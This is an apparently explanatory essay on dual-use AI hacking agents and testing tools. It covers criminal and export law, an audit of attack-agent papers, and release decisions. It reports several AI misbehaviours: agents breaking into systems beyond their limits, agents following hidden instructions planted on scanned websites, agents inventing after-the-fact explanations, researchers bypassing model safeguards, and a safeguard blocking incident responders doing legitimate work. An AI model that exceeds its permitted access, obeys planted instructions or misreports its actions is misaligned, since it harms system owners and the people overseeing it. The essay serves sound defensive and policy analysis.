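In 2025 the developer Muhammad Osama published HexStrike AI, which connects a language model to more than 150 existing security tools. The user describes a test in ordinary words, and the model chooses the tools and runs them. On 26 August 2025 the software company Citrix announced three flaws in NetScaler, its equipment for managing network traffic. The security firm Check Point reported that within hours, people on criminal forums were discussing how to exploit the flaws with HexStrike AI. Some said they had succeeded and offered to sell access to vulnerable devices.

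Check Point showed that these conversations took place, but a boast on a criminal forum isn't evidence of a break-in. Attackers had also exploited one of the flaws before Citrix announced it, so they did not need HexStrike AI. Check Point's warning that the tool could shorten an attack from days to under ten minutes was a prediction, and the company sells defences. Device owners reacted quickly. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for weaknesses, counted about 28,000 vulnerable devices at first and about 8,000 a week later.

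There is even less evidence about Villager, a tool from a Chinese group called Cyberspike that uses a language model to plan and run attacks with standard testing software. In September 2025, the security firm Straiker reported about 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that attackers could adopt Villager as they had Cobalt Strike. Straiker had some reason for suspicion, since an earlier Cyberspike product contained known malware for controlling other people's computers. But it did not identify any victims of Villager, and download counts include automated copying and downloads by curious researchers.

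A 2026 case is more serious because it has a named victim. Happe and colleagues report that somebody used an open-source agent to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. The autonomy is the hardest part to confirm, because a victim's records may look much the same whether a person or a model chose each step. Investigators would need the attacker's own records to tell.

The lack of confirmed attacks using HexStrike AI and Villager in 2025 is also only weakly reassuring, because such tools improve whenever someone connects a better model. Happe and colleagues mention an agent called cochise whose reported results improved 16- to 25-fold with models released around November 2025.

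### Do public tools help attackers or defenders more?

Two often-cited works on this question offer opinion and argument rather than measurement. Mario Silic surveyed security practitioners in 2013 and found that they saw both benefits and harms in dual-use tools. Tiffany Rad argued in 2015 that restrictions reduce the benefits more than the harms, because criminals can buy equivalent tools on the black market and law-abiding testers can't. Happe and Cito cite both works and lean towards open release.

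The history of Cobalt Strike only partly supports Rad's argument. Checks on buyers inconvenienced honest customers and did not keep the tool from criminals. But the later takedowns targeted unlicensed copies, so they could hurt criminals without affecting paying customers. Rad's argument is therefore stronger against banning a tool than against acting on unlicensed copies of it.

Several studies have measured the effects of publishing security flaws. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare flaws that became public immediately with flaws that only a limited group learned about first. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more of the clients, but did not increase the total number of attacks. The main harm was therefore that organisations had less time to install repairs, which matters most to those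 that are slow to install them.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) found a much larger effect in data from 11 million Windows computers. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone published them. After publication, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The researchers looked for flaws that attackers already knew, so these figures can't be applied to flaws in general. But they show that a few skilled attackers may use a flaw sparingly until publication lets others use it too.

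Publishing a flaw also speeds up its repair. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that software vendors that had not yet patched a flaw were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time once the flaw was public. A faster patch helps defenders only if they install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

These studies cover information about flaws rather than finished tools. In 2020, Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security firm Intezer, searched malware samples and published reports for 129 open-source attack tools. Many criminal and state-backed groups used these tools, but they rarely used the ones that required a lot of expertise. Litvak suggested that tool authors make new tools harder to use or leave unusual values in their output so that defenders can recognise them. MCP-Injector's removable header works in a similar way. Litvak's method could show which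 tools attackers had adopted, but not how many break-ins testers had prevented with the same tools.

### How far does this apply to fault injectors?

SATAN and Metasploit were useful to attackers because they could be used against computers the attacker didn't already have access to. Most fault injectors, like the timeout proxy, contain no exploit and don't give an outsider access.

Cobalt Strike is a closer comparison in one respect, since it also requires someone to get into the system first. Criminals wanted it anyway, so requiring access does not by itself make a tool safe. The risk depends on how much the tool adds to what an intruder can already do. Cobalt Strike lets intruders steal files, spread to other machines and launch ransomware. A fault injector mostly lets them cause errors, which is useful for sabotage but seldom profitable, and an intruder who controls an agent's connections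 can already do worse.

There is therefore little reason to vet the users of an ordinary fault injector, because vetting would burden every developer who wanted to test an agent and would keep very little from criminals.

Attack prompts are more like Metasploit's exploits, because anyone who can reach an agent can try them on it. Like Farmer and Venema, people who publish new ones could warn defenders first, ideally with a remedy and a way to detect the attack. But in 1995 administrators could close most of the eleven holes SATAN checked for by changing a setting or installing a patch. A company whose agent obeys a planted instruction may have no such remedy, so it would need more than nine days' notice and might still be vulnerable when the attack is published.

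## Can making or publishing a testing tool be illegal?

Publishing attack prompts before anyone can defend against them may be unwise, but it is seldom a crime. But many countries punish people who make or supply hacking tools. Security testers and criminals may need the same program, so lawmakers have tried to distinguish them by what the tool is designed for, what its author intends, or both.

### The Budapest Convention's compromise

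Most of these laws follow the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026. Article 6 of the convention requires parties to punish anyone who intentionally makes, sells or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for an offence such as breaking into a computer or seriously disrupting it. The person must also intend the program to be used for such an offence. The article excludes tools for authorised testing or protection.

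According to the Council of Europe's official commentary, the drafters debated at length whether to cover only tools designed exclusively for crime, or to cover every tool and let the defendant's intent decide the case. Under the first rule, prosecutors could hardly ever have proved that a program had no other use. The drafters compromised on tools designed "primarily" for crime, which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. They also required direct intent, so it is not enough that an author realises a stranger might misuse the program.

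The commentary's examples of legitimate tools include devices that companies design "to control the reliability of their information technology products", which is close to a definition of a fault injector.

Countries can opt out of part of Article 6. The United States, for instance, reserved the right not to punish people for tools designed to damage data or disrupt systems, though it can still prosecute a tool's author for helping with a particular crime.

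EU law uses almost the same words. Article 7 of *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), on attacks against information systems, covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for an offence and requires intent that they be used to commit one. The preamble adds that even a tool "particularly suitable" for an attack may have a legitimate purpose, but national laws can be stricter.

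### Germany: purpose has to show

Germany's version, section 202c of the criminal code, took effect in August 2007. It punishes making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose" is spying on or intercepting data, when done in preparation for such an offence. Other sections extend it to preparing computer sabotage, the part most relevant to fault injectors.

The word "primarily" was missing, and the government had said that crime need only be one of a program's purposes. Some developers acted before the courts had interpreted this wording. KisMAC's German developer stopped work on the program, which finds and tests wireless networks, that summer.

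Three people complained to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court. One ran a penetration-testing business, another was a professor who gave students security tools, and the third was a Linux user who had the network scanner nmap on his computer. In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to hear their complaints because the law, properly interpreted, did not threaten what they were doing.

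The court held that a program has a criminal purpose only if its developer wrote or modified it with the intention of using it for one of the listed crimes. Being suitable for those crimes is not enough. The intention must also be visible, either in the program itself or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. Dual-use tools therefore fall outside section 202c, even those especially good for attacks.

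The penetration tester's case was harder because he also collected malware from dubious internet forums, and the court thought some of it probably had a criminal purpose. But he used it only on the systems of clients who had agreed, so he wasn't preparing a crime. The court suggested he could reduce any remaining risk by keeping full records of his procedures and his clients' permission.

Germany accepts a weaker kind of intent than the treaty does. The court followed the prevailing view that a person need only expect others to use the program for crime and be willing to accept that. It agreed with the justice ministry that posting malware freely on the internet would suggest such acceptance. This intent test matters only for programs that already have a criminal purpose, so a developer can publish a dual-use tool without predicting what every user will do.

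### Britain: "likely to be used"

In Britain, section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it an offence to make or supply any article intending it to be used for computer misuse, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. The maximum sentence is two years. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so a text file of attack prompts counts as one.

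The wording leaves open what "likely" refers to. Suppose 10,000 people download a scanner and one in 1,000 of them is a criminal. The chance that any particular copy goes to a criminal is only 0.1%. If each download is independent, the chance that at least one copy does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995,

which is practically certain. If "likely" means that somebody, somewhere, will probably misuse the tool, the author of almost any popular scanner could be guilty. If it refers to the copy supplied, hardly any would be.

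The security industry saw the danger early. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that the government issued guidelines after lobbying from people who feared for their own research tools. The current guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors that they must prove belief and that suspicion is not enough. They should consider what the article does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it, for example by sending it to a vetted list of security professionals instead of posting it openly. The guidance also lists five questions:

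- Did the developer make it deliberately and solely to commit computer misuse?
- Is it sold widely through legitimate channels?
- Do many people use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial number of installations?
- How did its use in the offence compare with its original purpose?

These questions suit Metasploit better than a new research tool. A fault injector newly released by a university group has no sales, no established users and few installations, so three of the five answers look bad for reasons unrelated to crime. The guidance also doesn't bind the courts. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform the Act, complained in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020) that researchers still could not be sure of their legal position.

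### The UN convention

Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, closely follows the Budapest Convention's wording, including "primarily", the requirement of intent and the exclusion for authorised testing.

The UN Cybercrime Convention isn't in force yet. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories in early December but only three of the 40 ratifications needed. Britain has signed and the United States has not. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments are still arguing over how far outside groups may take part in meetings about the treaty. That dispute matters to security researchers, who would be well placed to tell governments when a national law covered testers' work.

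Even after the UN cybercrime convention takes effect, a tool's author will have to read national law. Vietnam, one of the three to have ratified it, declared that the treaty does not apply directly there and that it will carry out the provisions under its own law, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

### Export control

Even when making a tool is legal, its author may need a licence to send it abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods should be subject to export controls. In 2013, after reports that companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, its members added an entry on "intrusion software". This is software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or make a program run instructions supplied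 from outside.

The entry covered systems and programs for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology (roughly, the technical know-how) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. This exclusion was meant to spare victims, who might otherwise have broken export law by carrying an infected laptop across a border.

In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules based on the entry, and researchers objected strongly. Under the rules, an American who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to send the company a working exploit. Happe and colleagues note that such controls can also hinder international bug bounties. The United States did not adopt the proposal and went back to negotiate.

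In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or to cyber incident response, in which people share information to deal with an attack. These two exceptions cover only know-how, so a company that sells a finished attack program abroad can't rely on them. The members also narrowed the wording from "operating" and "communicating with" to "command and control".

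American rules based on the revised entry took effect in March 2022. An exception lets exporters send most of these items to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits on government customers in some countries. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than the intent Budapest requires, so an exporter can't safely ignore obvious warning signs. In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 requires an authorisation to export the listed items outside the Union.

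Neither the American nor the EU rules generally control software that anyone can freely obtain and pass on. The American rules call such software "published", and the EU rules call it "in the public domain". Source code on an open website normally qualifies, though the American rules set special conditions for some encryption software.

Export law can make a restricted release harder than a public one. Posting an attack tool for everybody takes it outside export control, while sending it only to vetted testers in other countries may require a licence or an exception. British prosecutors, by contrast, count a vetted list of recipients in the supplier's favour. Export law fits restricted software releases badly because it was written with arms sales in mind, where the worry is a private deal.

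### Three releases

A developer who publishes a proxy that fakes timeouts faces little legal risk. The proxy is designed for testing and is of little use to criminals, so a British prosecutor would struggle to prove that the developer believed misuse was likely. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software should not apply either, because the proxy doesn't create or deliver such software. That could change if the developer added a feature that installs the proxy on other people's machines without their knowledge.

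Whether publishing a library of prompt attacks is illegal depends on what the prompts do. Using a prompt that makes a chatbot swear may break the provider's terms, but it is hardly a crime, so a collection of such prompts isn't designed for crime. A collection of prompts that extract other travellers' passport numbers is more likely to be. Even then, it is unclear whether a model's refusal counts as a barrier, which puts the author's offence in doubt as well as the user's.

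A sentence in plain English also might not count as a "program", which the German law and the treaties require. A prosecutor might instead compare a prompt that reliably opens a protected database to a password, since Budapest also covers passwords, access codes and "similar data". That comparison would be weak for general attack prompts, which work on some systems and fail on others. British prosecutors don't face this problem because section 3A covers data. An openly published library should not be subject to export controls either way.

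*An agent that finds and exploits flaws by itself* is the riskiest of the three, although an author can still publish one lawfully. Its code may be identical whether or not its user has permission, so you often can't tell from the code alone whether the author meant it for testing. A feature that hides the agent from defenders is ambiguous too, because banks' testers have to avoid detection. A feature that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment would be much harder to explain as testing.

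If a user later connects a better model, the agent may become far more dangerous even though its author has done nothing. Under the German test, that should not change the author's purpose. In Britain, though, guilt depends on what the author believes when supplying each new copy, so an author who keeps supplying the agent after reports of break-ins could be committing an offence. Selling the agent abroad would probably also bring it under the Wassenaar entry, since it creates and delivers exploits.

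### What would count as evidence of purpose?

Courts can't read an author's mind, so the surrounding facts matter.

| Fact | Points towards testing | Points towards crime |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Explains how to connect the user's own agent and record the owner's permission | Explains how to enter strangers' accounts |
| Default target | A practice agent supplied with the tool | A named company's live booking agent |
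| Marketing | Advertisements to developers and testing firms | Posts on a criminal forum promising stolen data |
| Known buyers | Testers whose identity the seller has checked | Customers who ask for help attacking strangers |

None of these facts is decisive by itself. A researcher might name a live company because the flaw was found there, and a criminal can copy a respectable manual. Known buyers are the hardest fact to explain innocently. Adam Mudd, a British teenager, wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others. The program was used in 1.7 million attacks. He admitted computer misuse offences and received 21 months' detention after an appeal.

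### When does a notice help?

A notice such as Gupta's "pre-deployment testing" rule for ReliabilityBench is useful evidence when everything else about the tool is consistent with it. The German court gave weight to the fact that the professor's programs were called "security analysis tools", because the name suggested a legitimate purpose. A notice can also help an author defend against a British charge of intending misuse.

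The notice is less useful against a charge of supplying a tool that the author believed criminals would use, because an author can sincerely ask people not to attack strangers and still believe that many will. It may even help the prosecution by showing that the author had thought about the danger.

The German professor was in a similar position. He told his students that they must not hack other people's computers, but he assumed that a few did so anyway, and some cases had been reported to him. The court left open whether he had accepted the misuse in the legal sense, because his tools had no criminal purpose. In Germany, a notice is therefore hardly necessary for an ordinary dual-use tool and might not protect someone who distributes malware.

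A notice protects an author least when the author's own conduct contradicts it. Colton Grubbs, an American, sold a remote-control program called LuminosityLink to more than 6,000 customers and described it as a tool for system administrators. When he pleaded guilty, he admitted he knew many customers used it to get into computers without permission. In 2018 a court sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

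"Use only on systems you own or have permission to test" would fit the law better than "pre-deployment use only", because the treaties exclude *authorised* testing and do not mention deployment. For export purposes, the author should restrict only how people use the tool, because a rule against passing on copies could mean that the software no longer counts as published.

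## Do ethics statements and withheld code prevent misuse?

A notice about permission may help an author in court, but it can't stop anyone from misusing a tool. Academic authors often discuss the risks in an ethics statement or withhold their code as a precaution. Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse either precaution prevents, but there is better evidence on how often authors take each one.

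### An audit of 54 attack agents

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce AI agents for breaking into computers. They included a paper only if the agent was its main contribution, carried out attacks itself (even if a person had to approve each command), and had been tested in practice. They left out benchmarks, so their figures don't cover ReliabilityBench or similar fault injectors.

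Happe and Cito found 35 of the 54 papers by screening 215 results from Scopus, a database of published research. They found the other 19 among 186 papers that cite two early works in the field. Happe scored each paper on eleven points, two AI models repeated the scoring with the same instructions, and both auditors reviewed the disagreements. Happe and Cito had co-written five of the papers, so they were partly assessing their own work.

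| What the auditors looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| An ethics section | 37% had a separate section, and 31% had remarks elsewhere |
| Who is affected and who benefits | All named at least one group, and 56% named two or more |
| Harms weighed against benefits | 44% mentioned both, but only 7% weighed them and explained the decision to go ahead |
| Dual use | 57% recognised it |
| The effect of better models | 17% mentioned it, and 4% warned of more misuse |
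| Protection of the experiment | 91% described at least one measure, such as a sandbox |
| Ethics review | One paper mentioned a review, and nine others might have needed one |
| Reporting of new flaws | The only paper with new flaws reported them |
| Reporting of bypassed model safeguards | 17% bypassed safeguards, and none mentioned telling the provider |
| Release | 39% released code, and another 11% printed attack prompts |
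| Advice to defenders | 31% gave some, but only 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers |

Happe and Cito counted three things as concrete countermeasures: reporting a flaw or a bypass, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Only eight papers (15%) had any of these, while 31 recognised dual use. The share rises to a third if general advice, such as removing unneeded software, also counts.

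Authors who recognised dual use were more likely to offer some kind of help, but it was mostly general advice. Seven of their 31 papers included a concrete countermeasure, compared with one of the other 23, and the difference could be due to chance.

The 91% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a sandbox protects the laboratory and its neighbours only during the experiment, and someone who downloads the agent can run it without one.

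Half the papers (27 of 54) released neither code nor prompts. Only four of those gave security as the reason or restricted access, and the rest didn't mention release at all. Some of their authors may have wanted to sell the agent, or never got round to tidying up the code. The papers that did release something were more likely to recognise dual use (70% against 44%) and to offer some countermeasure (41% against 26%). With only 27 papers in each group, the difference in countermeasures could easily be chance, but there is no sign that authors who withheld their code were more careful in other ways.

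Nine papers described bypassing a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and in three more, researchers chose a model because its safeguards were weaker. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see a bypass as a by-product rather than a finding worth reporting. A provider may not be able to fix such a weakness fully, but researchers can report it in one email.

The audit measures what authors reported, so someone who warned a provider privately would still count as not having warned them. It also doesn't show whether attackers used any of the 54 agents. The person who hacked Thailand's finance ministry used an open-source agent called Hermes, which isn't in the audit, so withholding all 54 would not have kept Hermes from the attacker.

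### What conferences require

Conferences can influence authors before publication, because most researchers want their papers accepted. For 2026, the USENIX Security Symposium required the most thorough ethics statement, while the NDSS Symposium made the statement optional. The rules of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and those in ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* fell in between.

| Conference in 2026 | Ethics section | What authors had to address | Code |
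|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX | Always required | Everyone affected, the harms that remain, and why the authors decided to publish | Required at submission unless the authors justify an exception |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Always required, but could read "None" | Harm to users from newly found flaws, with a deadline for reporting the flaws | Strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS | Required if the work raised ethical concerns | Risks against benefits, and steps to reduce harm | Expected unless the authors justify an exception |
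| NDSS Symposium | Optional | Possible harm from doing and publishing the research | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |

Conferences can make authors write an ethics section. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) that when USENIX Security made the section mandatory in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Several of the 20 people in the field they interviewed warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, such as asking a language model to write the section.

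Happe and Cito expect the new rules to improve documentation more than mitigation, because authors can satisfy most of the requirements by describing who might be harmed. The requirements that call for action seldom apply to attack agents. A team that tests its agent on isolated machines, with no human participants, usually doesn't need an ethics review. An agent that only automates known attacks finds no new flaw for the team to report. Even under the USENIX rules, authors can list a harm as unmitigated, although reviewers can still reject the paper. Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask authors directly under what conditions they release their work and what help they offer defenders.

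USENIX's 2026 rules on sharing code let authors withhold an attack method to prevent misuse before defences are in place, and ACM CCS allowed a similar exception. This works well for a flaw that a vendor can patch, because the authors can release the code afterwards. No single patch would stop an agent that tries whatever might work, so its authors could invoke the exception for years or not at all.

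The 2027 conference rules don't settle whether ethics statements and withheld code prevent misuse. USENIX expects most papers to need little ethical analysis, so it has made its ethics appendix voluntary, though it strongly encourages authors to include one. It has also clarified that authors can show code to reviewers in confidence without publishing it, which is a sensible way to check a dangerous tool. The NDSS Symposium has kept its ethics section optional. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy now tells authors who present new tools to discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. That comes closer to the auditors' request, but authors can still discuss misuse more easily than they can provide a countermeasure.

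### Two opposite decisions in 2024

In April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois described an agent that exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when given a public description of each. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 and was 91 lines of code long. It exploited none of the flaws with the other models they tried. The researchers withheld the agent's prompt for ethical reasons but offered to share it on request.

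In August 2024, Andy Zhang and colleagues published Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, along with the code of an agent that attempts them. They argued for releasing the code because other researchers must be able to reproduce the results, and because security professionals already rely on openly published attack tools such as Metasploit. They also thought the release added little risk, given what others had already published.

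Reproducibility is still a good reason to publish a benchmark. Researchers can't compare two models fairly unless both attempt the same tasks, and the solution to an old competition task is of little use for attacking a real company. Reproducibility is a weaker reason to publish an attack agent, since reviewers can run the code confidentially.

The comparison with Metasploit has become less apt. An exploit for one flaw becomes less useful as people install the patch, but an agent can become more effective whenever somebody connects a better model. If an agent gets into 2% of test machines at release, a 16- to 25-fold improvement like the one reported for cochise would raise that to 32–50% without any change to the agent's code.

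Happe and colleagues note that researchers who build such agents often point to weak results as a reason not to fear misuse. That argument was reasonable in 2024, when Cybench's agents solved only tasks that human teams had finished in 11 minutes or less. By April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Weak results reported today are likely to be out of date within months, but only two of the 54 audited papers warned that better models would make misuse easier.

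But better models also make a specialised agent less necessary. A capable model could probably write something like Fang's 91-line agent today, so withholding the prompt at most delayed attackers. Publishing an agent helps attackers only to the extent that it adds to what the same model can do without it.

### Behaviour, impact and users

Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents differ from older attack tools because what they do, what they affect and who uses them have all become hard to predict at the same time.

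An agent may act differently on two runs against the same target, and its explanation of an action may be made up afterwards. A safety test before release therefore covers only some of what the agent might do.

A hacking agent's impact is open-ended because its developers don't aim it at a particular flaw. Someone who writes an ordinary exploit can warn one vendor and wait for the patch, but an agent's developers don't know whom to warn. The agent may also leave its target, because a website it scans could contain hidden instructions to attack a different site.

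The users are harder to predict because someone with no training can now describe a goal in ordinary words and leave the rest to an AI agent. Even users who mean no harm can overburden developers. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in early 2026 after AI-written ones overwhelmed them. The share of reports that described a real flaw had fallen from about 15% to 5%. The reports later became much better, and the developers now spend hours a day on good ones.

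Older tools were also unpredictable, but usually in only one or two of these ways. A network scanner can crash delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people can reach that equipment, and a penetration tester's contract limits what they may scan. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but it contains a known list of them and the user picks the target. Happe and colleagues argue that when all three become unpredictable together, nothing is left to compensate.

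This is a better argument against publishing agents freely than against using them. A company that runs an agent on a copy of its own system can block all outside connections, which makes the impact predictable again whatever the agent does. Someone who publishes an agent can't make strangers do the same. Requiring a person to approve each action may save an honest user from an accident, but it won't stop an attacker, who will approve everything.

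### What can a tool-maker be blamed for?

Happe and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the user, because people who delegate a task remain answerable for its foreseeable results. They also discuss a stricter theory by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Under that theory, everyone whose actions contributed to a harm is fully responsible by default, even if they did not intend it and each action was harmless on its own. A good enough reason can overturn that default.

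Happe and colleagues test these ideas by imagining a developer who builds the best available safeguards into an attack agent. Later, a user replaces the model with a more capable one, which gets round the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The developer contributed to the harm, but Happe and colleagues think it would be a mistake to blame the developer as if they had known this would happen.

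That seems right for the case as described, but the excuse gets weaker each year. In 2023, a developer could honestly say they did not expect models to improve so much. A developer who publishes an agent in late 2026 and lets anyone change its model knows that people will connect better ones. They may not know how a future model will defeat a particular safeguard, but they should assume some model will.

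Happe and colleagues ask developers to publish a safety review with the tool that states which actions the agent's code refuses, which it can't reliably prevent, and what someone could do by modifying it. They also ask for tests with at least two models, to separate the effects of the agent's code from those of the model. Few authors have results from such tests when they decide whether to publish.

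### Access for vetted users

A company that makes a model has more control than an agent's developer because it can keep the model on its own servers. It can then check who uses the model, watch for attacks and revoke access. Researchers call this structured access. Happe and colleagues recommend it, with identity checks, for models that are good at hacking.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a first group of users it chose itself, after reporting that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. These users were mainly large technology and security companies, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

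OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, relies more on people applying for access. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need a more permissive model apply separately.

Early access can give defenders a head start. Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser, reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, about 20 times its 2025 monthly average of 21.5. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited.

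An identity check shows who somebody is, but not what they will do. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. A check that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants lets in 10 criminals and turns away

9,900 × 0.1 = 990

honest people, or 11 for every criminal it stops. The company still has to watch what the 10 do, which is easier when it knows their names.

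Restricting access probably excludes some honest users more than others. Invitation lists favour famous companies, and identity checks are hardest on people who work under a pseudonym, have no employer to vouch for them, or live in a country the provider doesn't serve. A small travel company that can't afford a human penetration tester might benefit most from a capable model, but it is unlikely to be among the first invited.

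Companies don't always control who gets access to their models. Happe and colleagues mention that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. They also point out that American and Chinese companies make most of the widely used models, which leaves Europe and poorer countries dependent on decisions made elsewhere.

Safeguards can hinder defenders responding to an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's responders tried to use Anthropic's Opus to analyse the attack. Its cybersecurity safeguards blocked them, presumably because a request to examine attack code looks much like a request to write it. The responders switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards on the models that broke in, so for a while safeguards restricted only the defenders.

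Providers could prevent some of this by verifying incident responders before an emergency and making sure that verified responders face looser safeguards. A company would still be wise to keep an open-weight model ready, because a provider can be slow or change its mind.

Open-weight models also limit how long any gate can work. Anyone with suitable hardware can run them unobserved, and people have found ways to remove their built-in refusals. Happe and colleagues cite research in which small open-weight models already did well at some hacking tasks. Defenders have to use the months a gate can give them to repair their systems.

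### Two release decisions

Suppose a university group wants to publish a paper on each of two tools it has built. One, an injector, delays or alters the replies an AI agent gets from its tools. The other, an attack agent, looks for flaws in websites and exploits them.

The injector is an easy case because anyone who builds agents could use it to find faults before customers do, and, like the timeout proxy, it would add little to what an attacker could already do. Its safeguards are easy to remove, but the case for release doesn't depend on them. Defenders receive the whole tool and a list of faults to prepare for. The group should publish it openly, after checking that its examples of altered replies don't include working attacks on named products.

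The attack agent could help small companies test their websites cheaply, but it could help criminals too. To estimate how much, the group can run it on 100 practice websites and compare it with a general-purpose agent that uses the same model. It should then repeat the test with a stronger model. The results might look like this:

| Model | Sites the general-purpose agent breaks into | Sites the group's agent breaks into | Difference |
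|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in the paper | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| A stronger one | 60 | 66 | 6 |

The group's agent is more dangerous with the stronger model, but publishing it would help an attacker less, because the general-purpose agent is then almost as capable. With another design, the gap between the two agents might grow instead, so the group needs to test both models. It should also compare the cost and time of each attack, since a tool that does the same job for a tenth of the price helps criminals substantially.

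Given these results, the group should not publish the code yet. An attacker using the paper's model would get into 25 more sites out of 100. No safeguard inside the program would prevent that, because anyone with the code could delete a safeguard such as a list of approved targets. If withholding the code proves too cautious, the group can still publish it later.

A group that withholds its agent's source code can still publish the paper and show reviewers the code in confidence. It could also offer the agent as an online service that attacks a site only after the user proves control of the site by placing a token from the group on it. Users can't delete this check, because it runs on the group's server. However, an intruder who already controls a site could pass the check, and a site's owner may have no right to test the systems of the site's suppliers, so the service also needs limits on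 where the agent can go and a person to monitor it.

The group should do more than warn defenders. It can publish the traces that the agent leaves in a website's logs, and test whether the agent can be stalled by a tarpit, a decoy that keeps an attacking agent busy and wastes time and money. If the group had to bypass a model's safeguards, it should tell the model's provider before publishing the paper.

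The group should repeat the comparison whenever a much stronger model becomes available, and release the code once general-purpose agents do nearly as well at a similar cost. If it can't afford to run the service until then, it could lend the code to a few testing firms under contract. Small companies would then have to pay one of those firms for a test.
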